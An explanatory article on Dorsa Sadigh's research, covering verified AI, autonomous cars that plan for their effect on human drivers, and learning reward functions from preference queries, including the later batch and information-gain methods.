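# Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford's ILIAD lab and learning reward functions from human preferences

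## Berkeley, to 2017: verified AI and cars that plan for their effect on drivers

Dorsa Sadigh is a computer scientist who studies robots that work and drive among people. She earned her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry, with the dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017). She did much of the later research for it with Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist on her committee. By October 2017 she was at Stanford, where she leads the Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (ILIAD). According to her Stanford faculty profile, *Dorsa Sadigh*, she is an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering and a senior fellow at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, on partial leave from June 2025 to the end of May 2027. The recent papers on the lab's *Publications* page are mostly about robot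 manipulation and language models. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, Sadigh is best known for an older method, in which a robot learns what a person wants by asking which of two behaviours the person prefers. Before that, at Berkeley, she worked on how to prove things about AI systems and on how an autonomous car should plan when its own movements change what other drivers do.

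### Reward functions and where they come from

A robot needs a rule for choosing between behaviours. In this literature, the rule is a reward function, which gives each behaviour a numerical score, and the robot searches for the behaviour with the highest score. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up a stretch of behaviour. In the simulator Sadigh used, a car's state is its position, heading and speed, and an action combines a steering input and an acceleration.

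Nobody can write down a number for every possible trajectory. Sadigh therefore builds the reward out of features, which are measured properties of the driving, and weights, which fix how much each feature counts. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up, and the sum is the reward. The dissertation uses five features for driving:

- closeness to the edges of the road
- closeness to the middle of the lane
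- the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading lines up with the road
- closeness to the other car, measured with an elongated bell curve so that distance ahead and behind counts differently from distance to the side

A driver who likes to travel at the speed limit has a negative weight on the squared difference between the car's speed and the limit. One who is looking at a phone has, in effect, a small weight on closeness to other cars.

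Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights from demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator roughly maximises some reward function, with the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrated driving most probable. Sadigh collected the demonstrations from a single human driver, who drove in the simulator among cars on fixed routes.

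The method can only weight the features the designer chose, so more demonstrations will not reveal anything else drivers might care about.

### Verified AI

That weakness matters most to someone who wants a proof of safety. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what it would take to prove that a system containing machine learning is safe. They wrote the first version in July 2016, in response to a workshop on safety and control for AI, and revised it in October 2017. This account follows the revision.

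*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines verification as methods that give high confidence that a system will satisfy formal constraints, and cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that was mathematically checked against a formal specification. A verifier's inputs are a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property that should hold. It returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no, meaning a run of the system in which the property fails. Seshia and colleagues identify five obstacles to verifying AI systems this way, three of which concern the inputs.

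The environment is the hardest input to pin down. When engineers verify a device driver, they can let everything beyond its well-defined interface behave arbitrarily within loose bounds. If they model rush-hour traffic the same way, the verifier reports many crashes that no real driver would cause. Human drivers add to the difficulty, because a learned model of them depends on hand-coded features and on the quality of the data. Seshia and colleagues propose that the system "introspect", meaning that designers extract assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and choose ones the car can check while it drives. They also recommend gathering data actively to build environment models, and cite Sadigh's experiments with drivers in simulators.

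Verification also needs a formal property to check, and it is unclear how to define something like a pedestrian formally. Seshia and colleagues suggest that many components don't need an exact specification. They propose specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object, and leaving the image classifier inside it without an exact specification. They also want specifications that return a number as well as a yes or no, because machine learning uses rewards and costs. Sadigh's dissertation shows how this can work with Signal Temporal Logic, a language for stating requirements over time. Take the rule "always stay more than 3 metres from the car ahead" and a drive in which the gap is 5, then 4, then 3.5 metres. The score is the smallest margin, 0.5. A negative score would mean a violation. Sadigh remarks that such a score is analogous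 to a reward function over a trajectory, which connects her two lines of work.

The third input, the system itself, is normally a fixed program or circuit, but a neural network has a huge number of parameters and may change as new data arrives. Seshia and colleagues propose simplified models of learned components that engineers can analyse, along with explanations of the components' outputs. Any uncertainty in a prediction should carry through to the model of the whole system.

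Even with all three inputs, the search for a proof may never finish, because for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour, even whether the system can reach a given state is undecidable in general. The principle for this fourth obstacle is to develop a new class of randomised and quantitative methods. Some would generate test and training data that is legal, realistic and varied. Others would turn verification into optimisation and search for the worst violation of the specification. This is falsification, the search for a case in which a system breaks its specification, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

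The last obstacle, and perhaps the toughest according to Seshia and colleagues, is designing a system that is correct by construction, so that nobody has to verify it afterwards. They propose pairing a learner with a falsifier that feeds it counterexamples, and combining checks at design time with checks at run time. They expect full correctness by construction to be difficult, if not impossible, in many settings, including autonomous driving, and for those they recommend a verified backup that can take over from the complex controller.

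The journal version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, came out in CACM in July 2022. It keeps five challenge areas but gives three principles for each and maps which principles depend on which. Its worked example is an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to process camera images. Its additions include searching over meaningful changes to a scene, such as the colour of a car or the time of day, rather than arbitrary pixels, and inferring a component's requirements from an analysis of the whole system. The 2016 text was a research agenda with few results beyond simple cases, but by 2022 the open-source tools VerifAI and Scenic were in use on industrial-scale driving and aerospace systems.

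Sadigh's dissertation carries out some of the agenda. One chapter builds controllers for cars that share control with a human. Such a controller monitors whether its assumptions about the road still hold and prompts the driver to take over only when necessary, early enough to allow for the driver's reaction time. Another chapter, from work with Ashish Kapoor at Microsoft Research, extends Signal Temporal Logic to requirements that hold with a given probability, because sensors are noisy. Any guarantee holds only relative to the model of the environment. The environment on a road is largely people, but these chapters contain little about what other drivers will do.

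### Planning through the other driver

Autonomous cars of the time predicted where other drivers would go and then planned to stay out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) attribute the cars' excessive caution to this separation of prediction from planning. If the prediction of the other car is fixed before planning starts, the planner can't account for how the autonomous car's own movements might open a gap. A car that needs to merge into a dense lane therefore waits for a space, whereas a human driver would make one by edging in.

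The natural way to put the interaction back is a game with two players. The car and the driver each have a reward function, each acts to raise it, and neither knows the other's. Sadigh sets up this game and then drops it, for two reasons. Solving it is prohibitively expensive even when states and actions are discrete, and no method was known for continuous ones. It is also a poor description of people, who do not compute equilibria on the way to work. (If they did, there could be several equilibria, with no obvious way to select one.)

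The replacement is a leader-follower model. The driver looks at what the car is about to do over a short horizon, takes that as given, and responds in the way that is best by the driver's own reward function. The driver never tries to influence the car in return. Write r for the car's planned actions and h for the driver's, D for the driver's reward and A for the autonomous car's. The plan then involves one optimisation inside another:

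h(r) = the h that maximises D(r, h)

chosen r = the r that maximises A(r, h(r))

D comes from inverse reinforcement learning done before the drive. The car plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again from wherever both cars are then.

The trouble is speed. To improve r by small steps, the planner needs to know how A changes with r, and part of that change runs through the driver:

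dA/dr = ∂A/∂r + (∂A/∂h) · (dh/dr)

The first two derivatives on the right are routine. The last one, dh/dr, asks how the solution of an optimisation problem moves when the problem changes, and h(r) has no formula to differentiate. Implicit differentiation gets round this. At the driver's best response the slope of D with respect to h is zero. It must stay zero as r changes, because h(r) is by definition always the best response. Differentiating that condition with respect to r and solving gives

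dh/dr = −(∂²D/∂h²)⁻¹ · (∂²D/∂h∂r)

so the planner gets the driver's sensitivity from second derivatives of D at a single point, and an off-the-shelf optimiser (L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method) does the rest in close to real time.

For example, suppose h and r are single numbers, where h is the driver's speed and r is how far the car pushes into the driver's lane, and let D = −(h − 1 + 0.5r)². The slope of D in h is −2(h − 1 + 0.5r), which is zero when h = 1 − 0.5r. The second derivative in h is −2 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives dh/dr = −(−1)/(−2) = −0.5. The driver therefore slows by half a unit for each unit the car pushes into the lane.

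Suppose the car's reward is A = −h² − 0.25r², which rises as the driver slows and falls as the car pushes harder. If the planner includes the driver's response, dA/dr is 1 − r, so the car pushes to r = 1 and the driver slows to 0.5. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle differs only in setting dh/dr to zero. That leaves only the penalty for pushing, so the car stays at r = 0 and the driver continues at speed 1.

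### What ten drivers did

In simulation, the planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. A car rewarded for keeping the human driver's speed low merged in front of them and slowed them down. Another, rewarded for getting the human to move sideways, straddled two lanes and left the third free. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and the human went first.

In the dissertation's user study, 10 licensed drivers with at least two years' experience drove in a top-down simulator using a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward covered only ordinary good driving. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term for the desired effect on the human. Squared human speed was significantly lower when the car planned to slow the driver down (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). Drivers' lane position also shifted in the direction the reward favoured,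 whether left or right (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). At the intersection, significantly more people crossed first when the car planned for them to do so.

An F value compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. The large values here make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not measure the size of the effect, and the many trials came from only ten people. Sadigh also plotted a simulated driver who maximised the learned reward exactly, and the participants moved in the same direction as this driver without fully matching it. This mismatch is less of a problem for the planner, which needs only the direction and rough strength of a response, than for anyone hoping to prove something about the car. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) combined this work with its sequel and reported that a car was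 more efficient when it planned for the driver's response than when it treated the person as a moving obstacle.

### Probing a driver's style

One learned reward function cannot fit both the driver who brakes for a merging car and the driver who has not noticed it. Chapter 4 of the dissertation describes a car that keeps several candidate reward functions, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as the driver acts. Passive watching reveals little, because attentive and distracted drivers look alike on an empty stretch of road. Sadigh therefore adds a term to the car's reward for information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about which candidate is right. The car then nudges toward the next lane, brakes lightly in front of the other car or inches into the intersection, because attentive and distracted drivers react differently to these moves. In the user study, eight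 licensed drivers watched the road in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. Compared with passive watching, probing raised the estimated probability that a driver was attentive when that was true, and lowered it when the driver was distracted. As a shortcut, Sadigh modeled the distracted driver by taking the learned weights and lowering the ones for collision avoidance by hand. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found that passive watching also fails to reveal the speed a driver would like to travel. Without a probe, the autonomous car estimates that the human behind it wants to go exactly as fast as it does.

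### Influence or manipulation

A car that blocks two lanes so that someone will move to a third could be accused of manipulating that driver. Innovators Under 35's admiring profile, *Dorsa Sadigh* (2021), describes the simulated car as developing "an attitude" and forcing drivers to change lanes by swerving toward them. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, notes that optimising the autonomous car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" what the human-driven car does.

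Her defence is that influence is already part of driving. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a lane change, in which a car edges over and the cars behind make room, and describes the aim as influence toward "safer outcomes". The first half of this is right. A car that always yields also affects the people around it, including whoever is stuck behind. There is a further point in the planner's favour: within one planning horizon it assumes that the driver correctly foresees what the car will do, so the influence works by changing the driver's real options and needs no false belief. (Constant replanning weakens this, as the car can abandon a merge once the driver has braked for it.)

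The second half does not follow from the mathematics. The planner uses the driver's reward D only to predict what the driver will do. A does not penalize a loss to the driver unless a designer adds that penalty, and in the slow-down experiment the designer had instead rewarded such a loss. Whether outcomes are *safer* therefore depends on who chooses A and for what purpose. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) addresses this gap. It warns that game-theoretic planning was making autonomous cars more aggressive, and it formally defines a courtesy term that designers can add to the objective. It also reports that courtesy helps to explain how people drive in recorded traffic. Adding such a term seems the right kind of answer, though the manufacturer still decides how much weight to give it.

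The complaint applies more strongly to probing, because the car puts a stranger at a small risk to learn something. Sadigh keeps collision avoidance in the objective while the car probes, and in the study the car backed off from distracted drivers.

She acknowledges that modeling the driver as a best responder "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", where a person might exploit the car's caution or refuse to give way on principle. The 2016 planner gives every driver the same reward function. The probing work lets this function vary, but only among a short list of candidates. The planner handles one human driver at a time, over a short horizon, in a simple simulator. In the probing experiments, the car's ordinary reward, a trade-off between safety and reaching a goal, was also insufficient. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the human's, left the road or collided.

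## 2017: learning a reward function by asking for comparisons

Demonstrations are a good source for learning how people drive, which Sadigh's planner required, but they are less useful for learning how someone would like a robot to behave. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the robot show a person two trajectories and ask which was better, a question known as a preference query. They presented the method at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2017, and a chapter of the dissertation covers the same work.

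### Why demonstrations and ratings fall short

Most people can't steer the seven joints of a robot arm at once, so they can't show the arm the movement they want. They can show a car how they drive, but they may want it to drive differently. The most informative situations are also the hardest to demonstrate. An algorithm can't stage a near-collision on a real road, for example, so the person would have to demonstrate the right response by remote control in a simulator.

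The robot could instead ask for a number, such as a safety rating from 1 to 10 for each manoeuvre, but people find it hard to assign precise numbers to behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

The drawback is that the answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, so a learner that depends on such answers has to choose its questions well. This is the aim of active learning.

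### What one answer teaches

The reward is the same weighted sum of features as in the driving work, with each feature added up over the whole trajectory. Write φ for the features of trajectory A minus those of trajectory B, and w for the weights. The gap in reward between the two is then w·φ, the weighted sum of those differences. People make mistakes, especially when two options are close, so Sadigh and colleagues model the answer as noisy:

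P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ))

If the two trajectories have equal reward, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A's reward is one point higher, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95%.

The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible weight vector. At the start, all vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely. The limit on length matters little, because doubling every weight doesn't change which trajectory is better. It does affect the noise, since under this formula longer vectors mean more reliable answers. After each answer, the algorithm applies Bayes' rule, up to a rescaling, by multiplying the probability of each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

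In a simple example, there are two features and four equally likely candidate weight vectors. Trajectory A scores 2 higher than B on the first feature and 1 higher on the second, so φ = (2, 1). The person prefers A.

| Weights | Reward gap, A minus B | Probability of answering "A" | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
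| (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The answer makes the two vectors with a negative weight unlikely, but it barely changes how likely (1, 0) is relative to (0, 1). No vector's probability drops to zero, so later answers can still outweigh a mistaken one.

### Choosing the question

Before rescaling, the four beliefs in the example add up to 0.5, down from 1, so in the paper's terms the answer has removed half of the volume. Volume removal means choosing the query that is expected to remove the most. Because the person could give either answer, the algorithm scores each query by the smaller of the two possible removals, which equals the probability of the less likely answer. The best query is therefore the one whose answer is hardest for the learner to predict.

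If the learner in the example repeated its question, the query would score only 0.30, because the learner already assigns "A" a probability of 0.70. A pair of trajectories with φ = (1, −1) sets the two features against each other. The learner assigns "A" a probability of 0.53 for this pair, so the query scores 0.47, and the answer will help distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

Active methods usually picked the next query from a fixed or sampled list. A driving query contains the starting state of both cars, the other car's movements, and two candidate drives for the person's own car. With a steering and an acceleration input at each of five time steps, the controls alone come to about thirty numbers, so a list of manageable length covers the possible queries only sparsely.

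Sadigh and colleagues therefore build each query from scratch by continuous optimisation. The starting state and the controls determine the trajectories through the car's equations of motion, the trajectories determine φ, and φ determines the volume removed. Every step is differentiable, so an optimiser can compute how a slight turn of the wheel would change the volume removed and adjust all the inputs together. The simulated car can drive every resulting trajectory, because the optimiser changes only inputs that the car accepts. Sadigh points out that the method can also construct dilemmas with two bad outcomes, which would almost never appear in recorded driving.

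The expected volume is an integral over all weight vectors, which the algorithm approximates by averaging over a sample of them. When a random walk samples from an arbitrary distribution in several dimensions, it may get stuck on one peak and never find another. The belief here has no separate peaks because it is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. The uniform starting belief and the logistic formula for each answer are both log-concave. A product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the belief remains log-concave after any number of answers. Algorithms exist that can sample from such distributions in polynomial time.

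Sadigh and her colleagues use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that uses only the relative probabilities of neighbouring points, so they never need to rescale the belief. They also replace the logistic formula in the update with a simpler function of similar shape. This function keeps the probability of weight vectors that agree with the answer unchanged and shrinks the probability of the others exponentially. The zero vector is always one of its maxima, so the walk has a good starting point without a search.

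### The guarantee

Choosing the best question at each step is a greedy strategy, and planning several questions ahead might do better. Sadigh proves that, for any ε between 0 and 1, greedy querying with ln(1/ε) times as many questions removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy. With ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so 30 greedy questions remove at least 95% of what the best strategy would remove with 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question asked after others have been answered removes, on average, no more volume than it would have removed before them.

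The theorem does not account for errors from sampling or from the optimiser, which can stop at a query that is only locally best. It also assumes that people answer as the logistic formula predicts, and it applies to the logistic update rather than the simpler function the algorithm uses in practice. If the cars' dynamics allow no pair of trajectories that separates the remaining candidates, even the best strategy makes little progress.

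A query can also remove volume without teaching the robot anything. Under the logistic formula, comparing two identical trajectories would remove half the volume, a flaw that later work had to fix. The objective also ignores how hard a question is for the person. This is the central criticism in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a follow-up on query design, which warns that a robot that simply minimises its uncertainty may ask things people struggle to answer. When the robot only needs to find the best trajectory, not learn the whole reward function, later query rules based on regret use answers more efficiently, according to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning.

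### Simulated and real users

The simulation used the five driving features and a hidden set of true weights. An ideal simulated user who knew these weights answered the queries. Sadigh measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way.

She compared the method with two weaker versions. The non-active version drew a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief, and showed the best drive under each, so its questions were sensible but not chosen for how informative they would be. The other version chose queries actively, but from a sampled set instead of synthesising new ones. The full method did significantly better than the non-active version (t(1999) = 122.4, p < 0.0001) and the non-synthesising one (t(1999) = 35.4, p < 0.0001). Dividing each t value by the square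 root of 2,000, the number of pairs, gives average gaps of about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, so choosing questions actively made much more difference than synthesising them. After 200 queries the learned weights were close to the true ones.

In another test, Sadigh dropped the requirement that queries be real trajectories and let each algorithm choose the feature differences directly. All the algorithms did better, and choosing queries actively still helped, but synthesizing them no longer did. Feature differences have only five dimensions here, so a sampled set covers them well, and searching a list can't get stuck at a local optimum as a continuous optimiser can. Synthesis helps with real trajectories because informative ones that a car can drive are hard to find.

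In the usability study, each participant answered ten queries. That is few for learning five weights, and the algorithm started from a reference distribution rather than with no prior information. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so participants used a 7-point scale to rate driving trajectories generated from the learned weights, a slightly altered version of them, and a heavily altered version. The heavily altered version was used to check that the learned weights beat clearly different ones, and the slightly altered version to test whether they were at least locally optimal.

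Participants preferred the driving produced by the learned weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concedes that the study does not show that people can use the method to personalise a car. She blames the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers can change it only by a limited amount.

Later evidence supports her diagnosis of the features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues returned to the driving task with 15 licensed drivers. Each driver answered 100 active queries and then a standard test set of 75. Adding one feature learned by a neural network to four hand-coded ones improved predictions of test answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

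Katz and colleagues also show that an optimiser free to invent questions can produce unrealistic ones. In one example, generated with a later query rule based on information gain, the choice is between a car that crashes repeatedly into another vehicle and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer may be informative about collision avoidance, but a driver would consider neither option. Katz and colleagues instead showed the best drive under each of two weight vectors, as Sadigh's non-active version had done, but they picked vectors that were probable and far apart.

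### The other 2017 paper, and earlier work

Christiano and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2017, a month before the conference where Sadigh's was presented. It models people's answers with the same logistic formula, but adds a 10% chance that the person responds at random. It also replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so no designer has to list the features. While people compare clips of one to two seconds, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the simulated robot's policy, the rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. The algorithm improves the policy by trial and error, using the current estimate of the reward. The next questions use clips of the robot's latest behaviour.

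This flexibility requires many more answers. The paper used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, while Sadigh's study used ten per person. But the method could teach behaviour that would be very hard to describe in a hand-written reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

Sadigh's method chooses each question much more carefully. Christiano and colleagues train several copies of the reward network, usually three, and ask about the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most. They call this "a crude approximation" and report that on some tasks it did worse than random questions. They also saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further, because labelling already cost about as much as computing (roughly $36 for 5,000 labels, against $25 for the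 computing in one run). Choosing questions carefully helps most when one person must teach one robot and a handful of features can describe what that person wants.

Preference queries predate both groups' work. *APRIL* (2012), by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, already chose its comparisons actively and needed only a couple of dozen. The expert said whether each new trajectory improved on the best one so far. APRIL used an approximate rule for choosing questions, which worked in high-dimensional continuous spaces but had no near-optimality guarantee. Sadigh and her co-authors added the synthesis of whole driving scenarios, including other moving cars, and a bound on how much worse greedy question selection can be than optimal selection.

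### How wrong the learned reward may be

Comparisons, like demonstrations, can't correct an error that comes from a missing feature. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) asked how large the error can get before a car that plans with the learned reward collides. The work first appeared as a chapter of the dissertation and applies the falsification approach from the verified-AI agenda to a model of a person.

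They assume that the learned reward of every trajectory is within δ of its true reward, which may have any form and need not depend on the chosen features. The falsifier looks for the driver's action that is worst for the autonomous car, among all actions that would be optimal under some reward function within that bound. There are infinitely many such functions, but the main theorem shows that it is enough to check every action whose learned reward is above the optimum minus 2δ.

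Suppose the driver's best action scores 10 under the learned reward and δ = 1. The falsifier must check every action that scores above 8, which is 2δ below the best, because the learned reward can be too low for one action and too high for the other. For example, an action that scores 8.5 might truly be worth 9.4 and the supposed best only 9.1, so the driver would choose the action that scores 8.5. The driver would never choose an action that scores 7.9, because it is worth less than 8.9 and the supposed best is worth more than 9.

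The check took a quarter of a second on average. The falsifier found a collision once δ reached 0.11 in a simulated lane change and 0.025 at an intersection.

To estimate the real δ, Sadigh and colleagues again used preference queries, asking 100 of them. If the learned reward scores B 0.3 higher than A and the person still prefers A, the errors on the two trajectories must differ by more than 0.3. Many such answers give a distribution of errors, which can be used to set a bound. This step assumes that people answer consistently, so it counts a slip of attention as an error in the reward. The 2017 method instead treats some answers as mistakes. The queries also measure what people prefer, which may differ from what they do when driving. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge this difference but accept preferences as a reasonable estimate.

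They settled on δ = 0.1, at a confidence level they give as 0.74. By their own definition, 0.74 would be the tolerated error, which would leave a confidence of only 0.26. At δ = 0.1, the intersection manoeuvre fails and the lane change passes by 0.01. They suspect the search got stuck at local optima in the intersection case. A better search of the lane change might eliminate that 0.01 margin.

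## 2018 to 2022: better questions and better models of the person

The 2017 method needed few answers, but people had to wait a long time for each question. After every answer, the computer drew a new sample of plausible weight vectors and then searched for the next pair of trajectories. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) timed this at 79 seconds per question in the driving simulator and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. At the slower rate, twenty questions take more than an hour. Erdem Bıyık, then a graduate student in Sadigh's lab at Stanford, led much of the work that fixed the method.

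### Ten questions at a time

Bıyık and Sadigh prepared the questions in batches of ten. Their program draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories once, at the start. For each batch, it scores these pairs by how hard the answer is to predict and keeps the 200 hardest. It keeps more than ten because the top ten tend to be near-copies of one another, and after the first answer the other nine would add little.

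They tried three ways to keep a batch varied. The first sorts the 200 candidates into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. The second does the same using only the candidates on the outer edge of the set, which lie further apart. The third, successive elimination, finds the two candidates that are most alike, deletes the one with the more predictable answer, and repeats until ten remain.

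Batches cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. With successive elimination, the batch version was 14 to 46 times faster than the one-at-a-time version, depending on the task. The comparison favours batches, because the one-at-a-time version had to optimise continuous controls while the batch version searched a ready-made list. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge the possible bias, but point out that the one-at-a-time version would still have to resample the weight vectors after every answer.

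The drawback is that no question in a batch can be based on the answers to the others. In a simple linear simulation, the one-at-a-time method needed the fewest questions, and successive elimination did best on average among the batch methods. The guarantee is also weaker. The proof assumes that only the best question in each batch rules anything out, so it requires ten times as many questions as before.

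Ten people then answered 150 questions on each of two tasks. Their driving preferences were similar, as in 2017. In the other task, a simulated robot tossed a ball towards two baskets, and preferences differed. Some people wanted the green basket, some wanted the red, and some preferred a long throw to hitting the wrong basket. The method can therefore tell people apart when their preferences differ, which the 2017 study had not shown, but it needed about 100 answers per person.

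### Questions a person can answer

A question can be quick to generate but impossible to answer. Suppose a robot is learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, and it starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the possibilities exactly in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

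The extreme case is a question with two identical trajectories. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that no question scores higher under volume removal if the person must pick one of the two and the probabilities of the choices add up to 1, as they do under the logistic formula. Each answer has a probability of 0.5 whatever the weights are, so the answer is as hard to predict as possible but teaches the robot nothing. If people can also answer "About Equal", identical pairs no longer score highest, but they come close. With the paper's settings, its formulas give an identical pair an expected removal of 0.64, and the maximum for any question with three answers is 0.67.

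The 2017 algorithm appears to escape this problem, thanks to the simpler function that it used in place of the logistic formula. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write that function as

P(person prefers A) ≈ min(1, exp(w·φ))

For identical trajectories φ is zero, so the function gives 1 for both answers and neither answer removes any volume. If the algorithm also scores its questions with this function, as their equations imply, an identical pair gets the lowest possible score and a nearly identical pair scores only slightly higher. The flaw therefore comes from combining volume removal with the logistic formula, which is the combination *Asking Easy Questions* analyses. The paper has another explanation for why volume removal had worked in practice, which is that the optimiser got stuck at local optima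 that were more useful than the global one.

Its remedy is to choose questions by information gain, which Sadigh had already used to make a car probe drivers. For a question, it can be written as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer, measured in bits:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The subtracted term is how unsure a person with a given set of weights would be about the answer, averaged over the robot's beliefs about the weights.

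Volume removal can give the same score to two questions that differ in information gain. Suppose that for the first question, every candidate weight vector predicts a 50/50 answer. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and so is the person's, so the gain is 0. For the second question, half the candidates predict A with 95% probability and the other half with 5%. The robot is still at 50/50, but the person's uncertainty is only about 0.29 bits, so the gain is about 0.71 bits. If the answer is A, the robot's belief in the half that predicted it rises from 50% to 95%.

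In simulations of four tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, with or without the "About Equal" option. It also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. In the user study, 15 people did the driving and ball-tossing tasks in simulation, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). For driving and tossing, they also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs (p < 0.05 and p < 0.005, respectively) and preferred the behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

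### When to stop asking

Each question also takes the person's time. *Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a penalty for this from each question's information gain and stops when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. It also claims that greedily choosing questions by information gain has the same kind of near-optimality guarantee as volume removal.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues dropped that claim in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). The guarantee requires diminishing returns after every possible answer, but information gain has them only on average. Suppose the robot is 90% sure which of two weight vectors is right, and a person has a 70% chance of answering a question the way the true weights predict. The expected information gain from that question is about 0.04 bits. A surprising answer lowers the robot's confidence to 79%, and the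 expected gain from asking the same question again rises to about 0.08 bits.

The journal article keeps the stopping rule, which the same example undermines. Its proof compares stopping with asking a fixed list of further questions. A robot that can decide again after each answer might do better to ask one more question, even if that question alone is not quite worth asking, because a surprising answer could make the next one worthwhile. The rule is still a sensible guide to when questions have become a nuisance, but it can make the robot stop too early.

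Bıyık and colleagues also say that the older guarantee for volume removal is little indication of how well the robot learns, because asking a person to compare two identical trajectories maximizes the volume removal objective but teaches the robot nothing.

Batch methods also work with information gain, because they require only a belief over the weights and a greedy rule for choosing questions. The lab's APReL library (2021) collects these query rules and batch methods so that other researchers can compare them.

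### Starting from a demonstration

Because each comparison reveals so little, a robot that starts with no idea of the task spends many questions finding the right region. A demonstration, even a clumsy one, contains much more. Palan and colleagues therefore ask for a demonstration first and use it to set the starting belief:

belief in w ∝ exp(β w·Φ)

Here Φ stands for the features of the demonstrated trajectory, and β is small if people demonstrate badly. In most of the journal article's experiments β is 0.02, so a weight vector that scores the demonstration 50 points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Comparisons then refine this belief by Bayes' rule, as before. (The formula is a shortcut. It leaves out a normalising term that depends on the weights, so it favours weights that score the demonstration highly even if they score other trajectories just as highly.)

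In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a reaching task for the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, because the extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong reward functions.

Fifteen participants then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each used both inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and the combined method, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers then tested the arm in a changed layout. Participants said that the combined method did the task better and that they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for both). In many cases, the arm trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal because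 it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one test layout.

People did not find the combined system significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question, and one had trouble understanding a question. This study still used volume removal.

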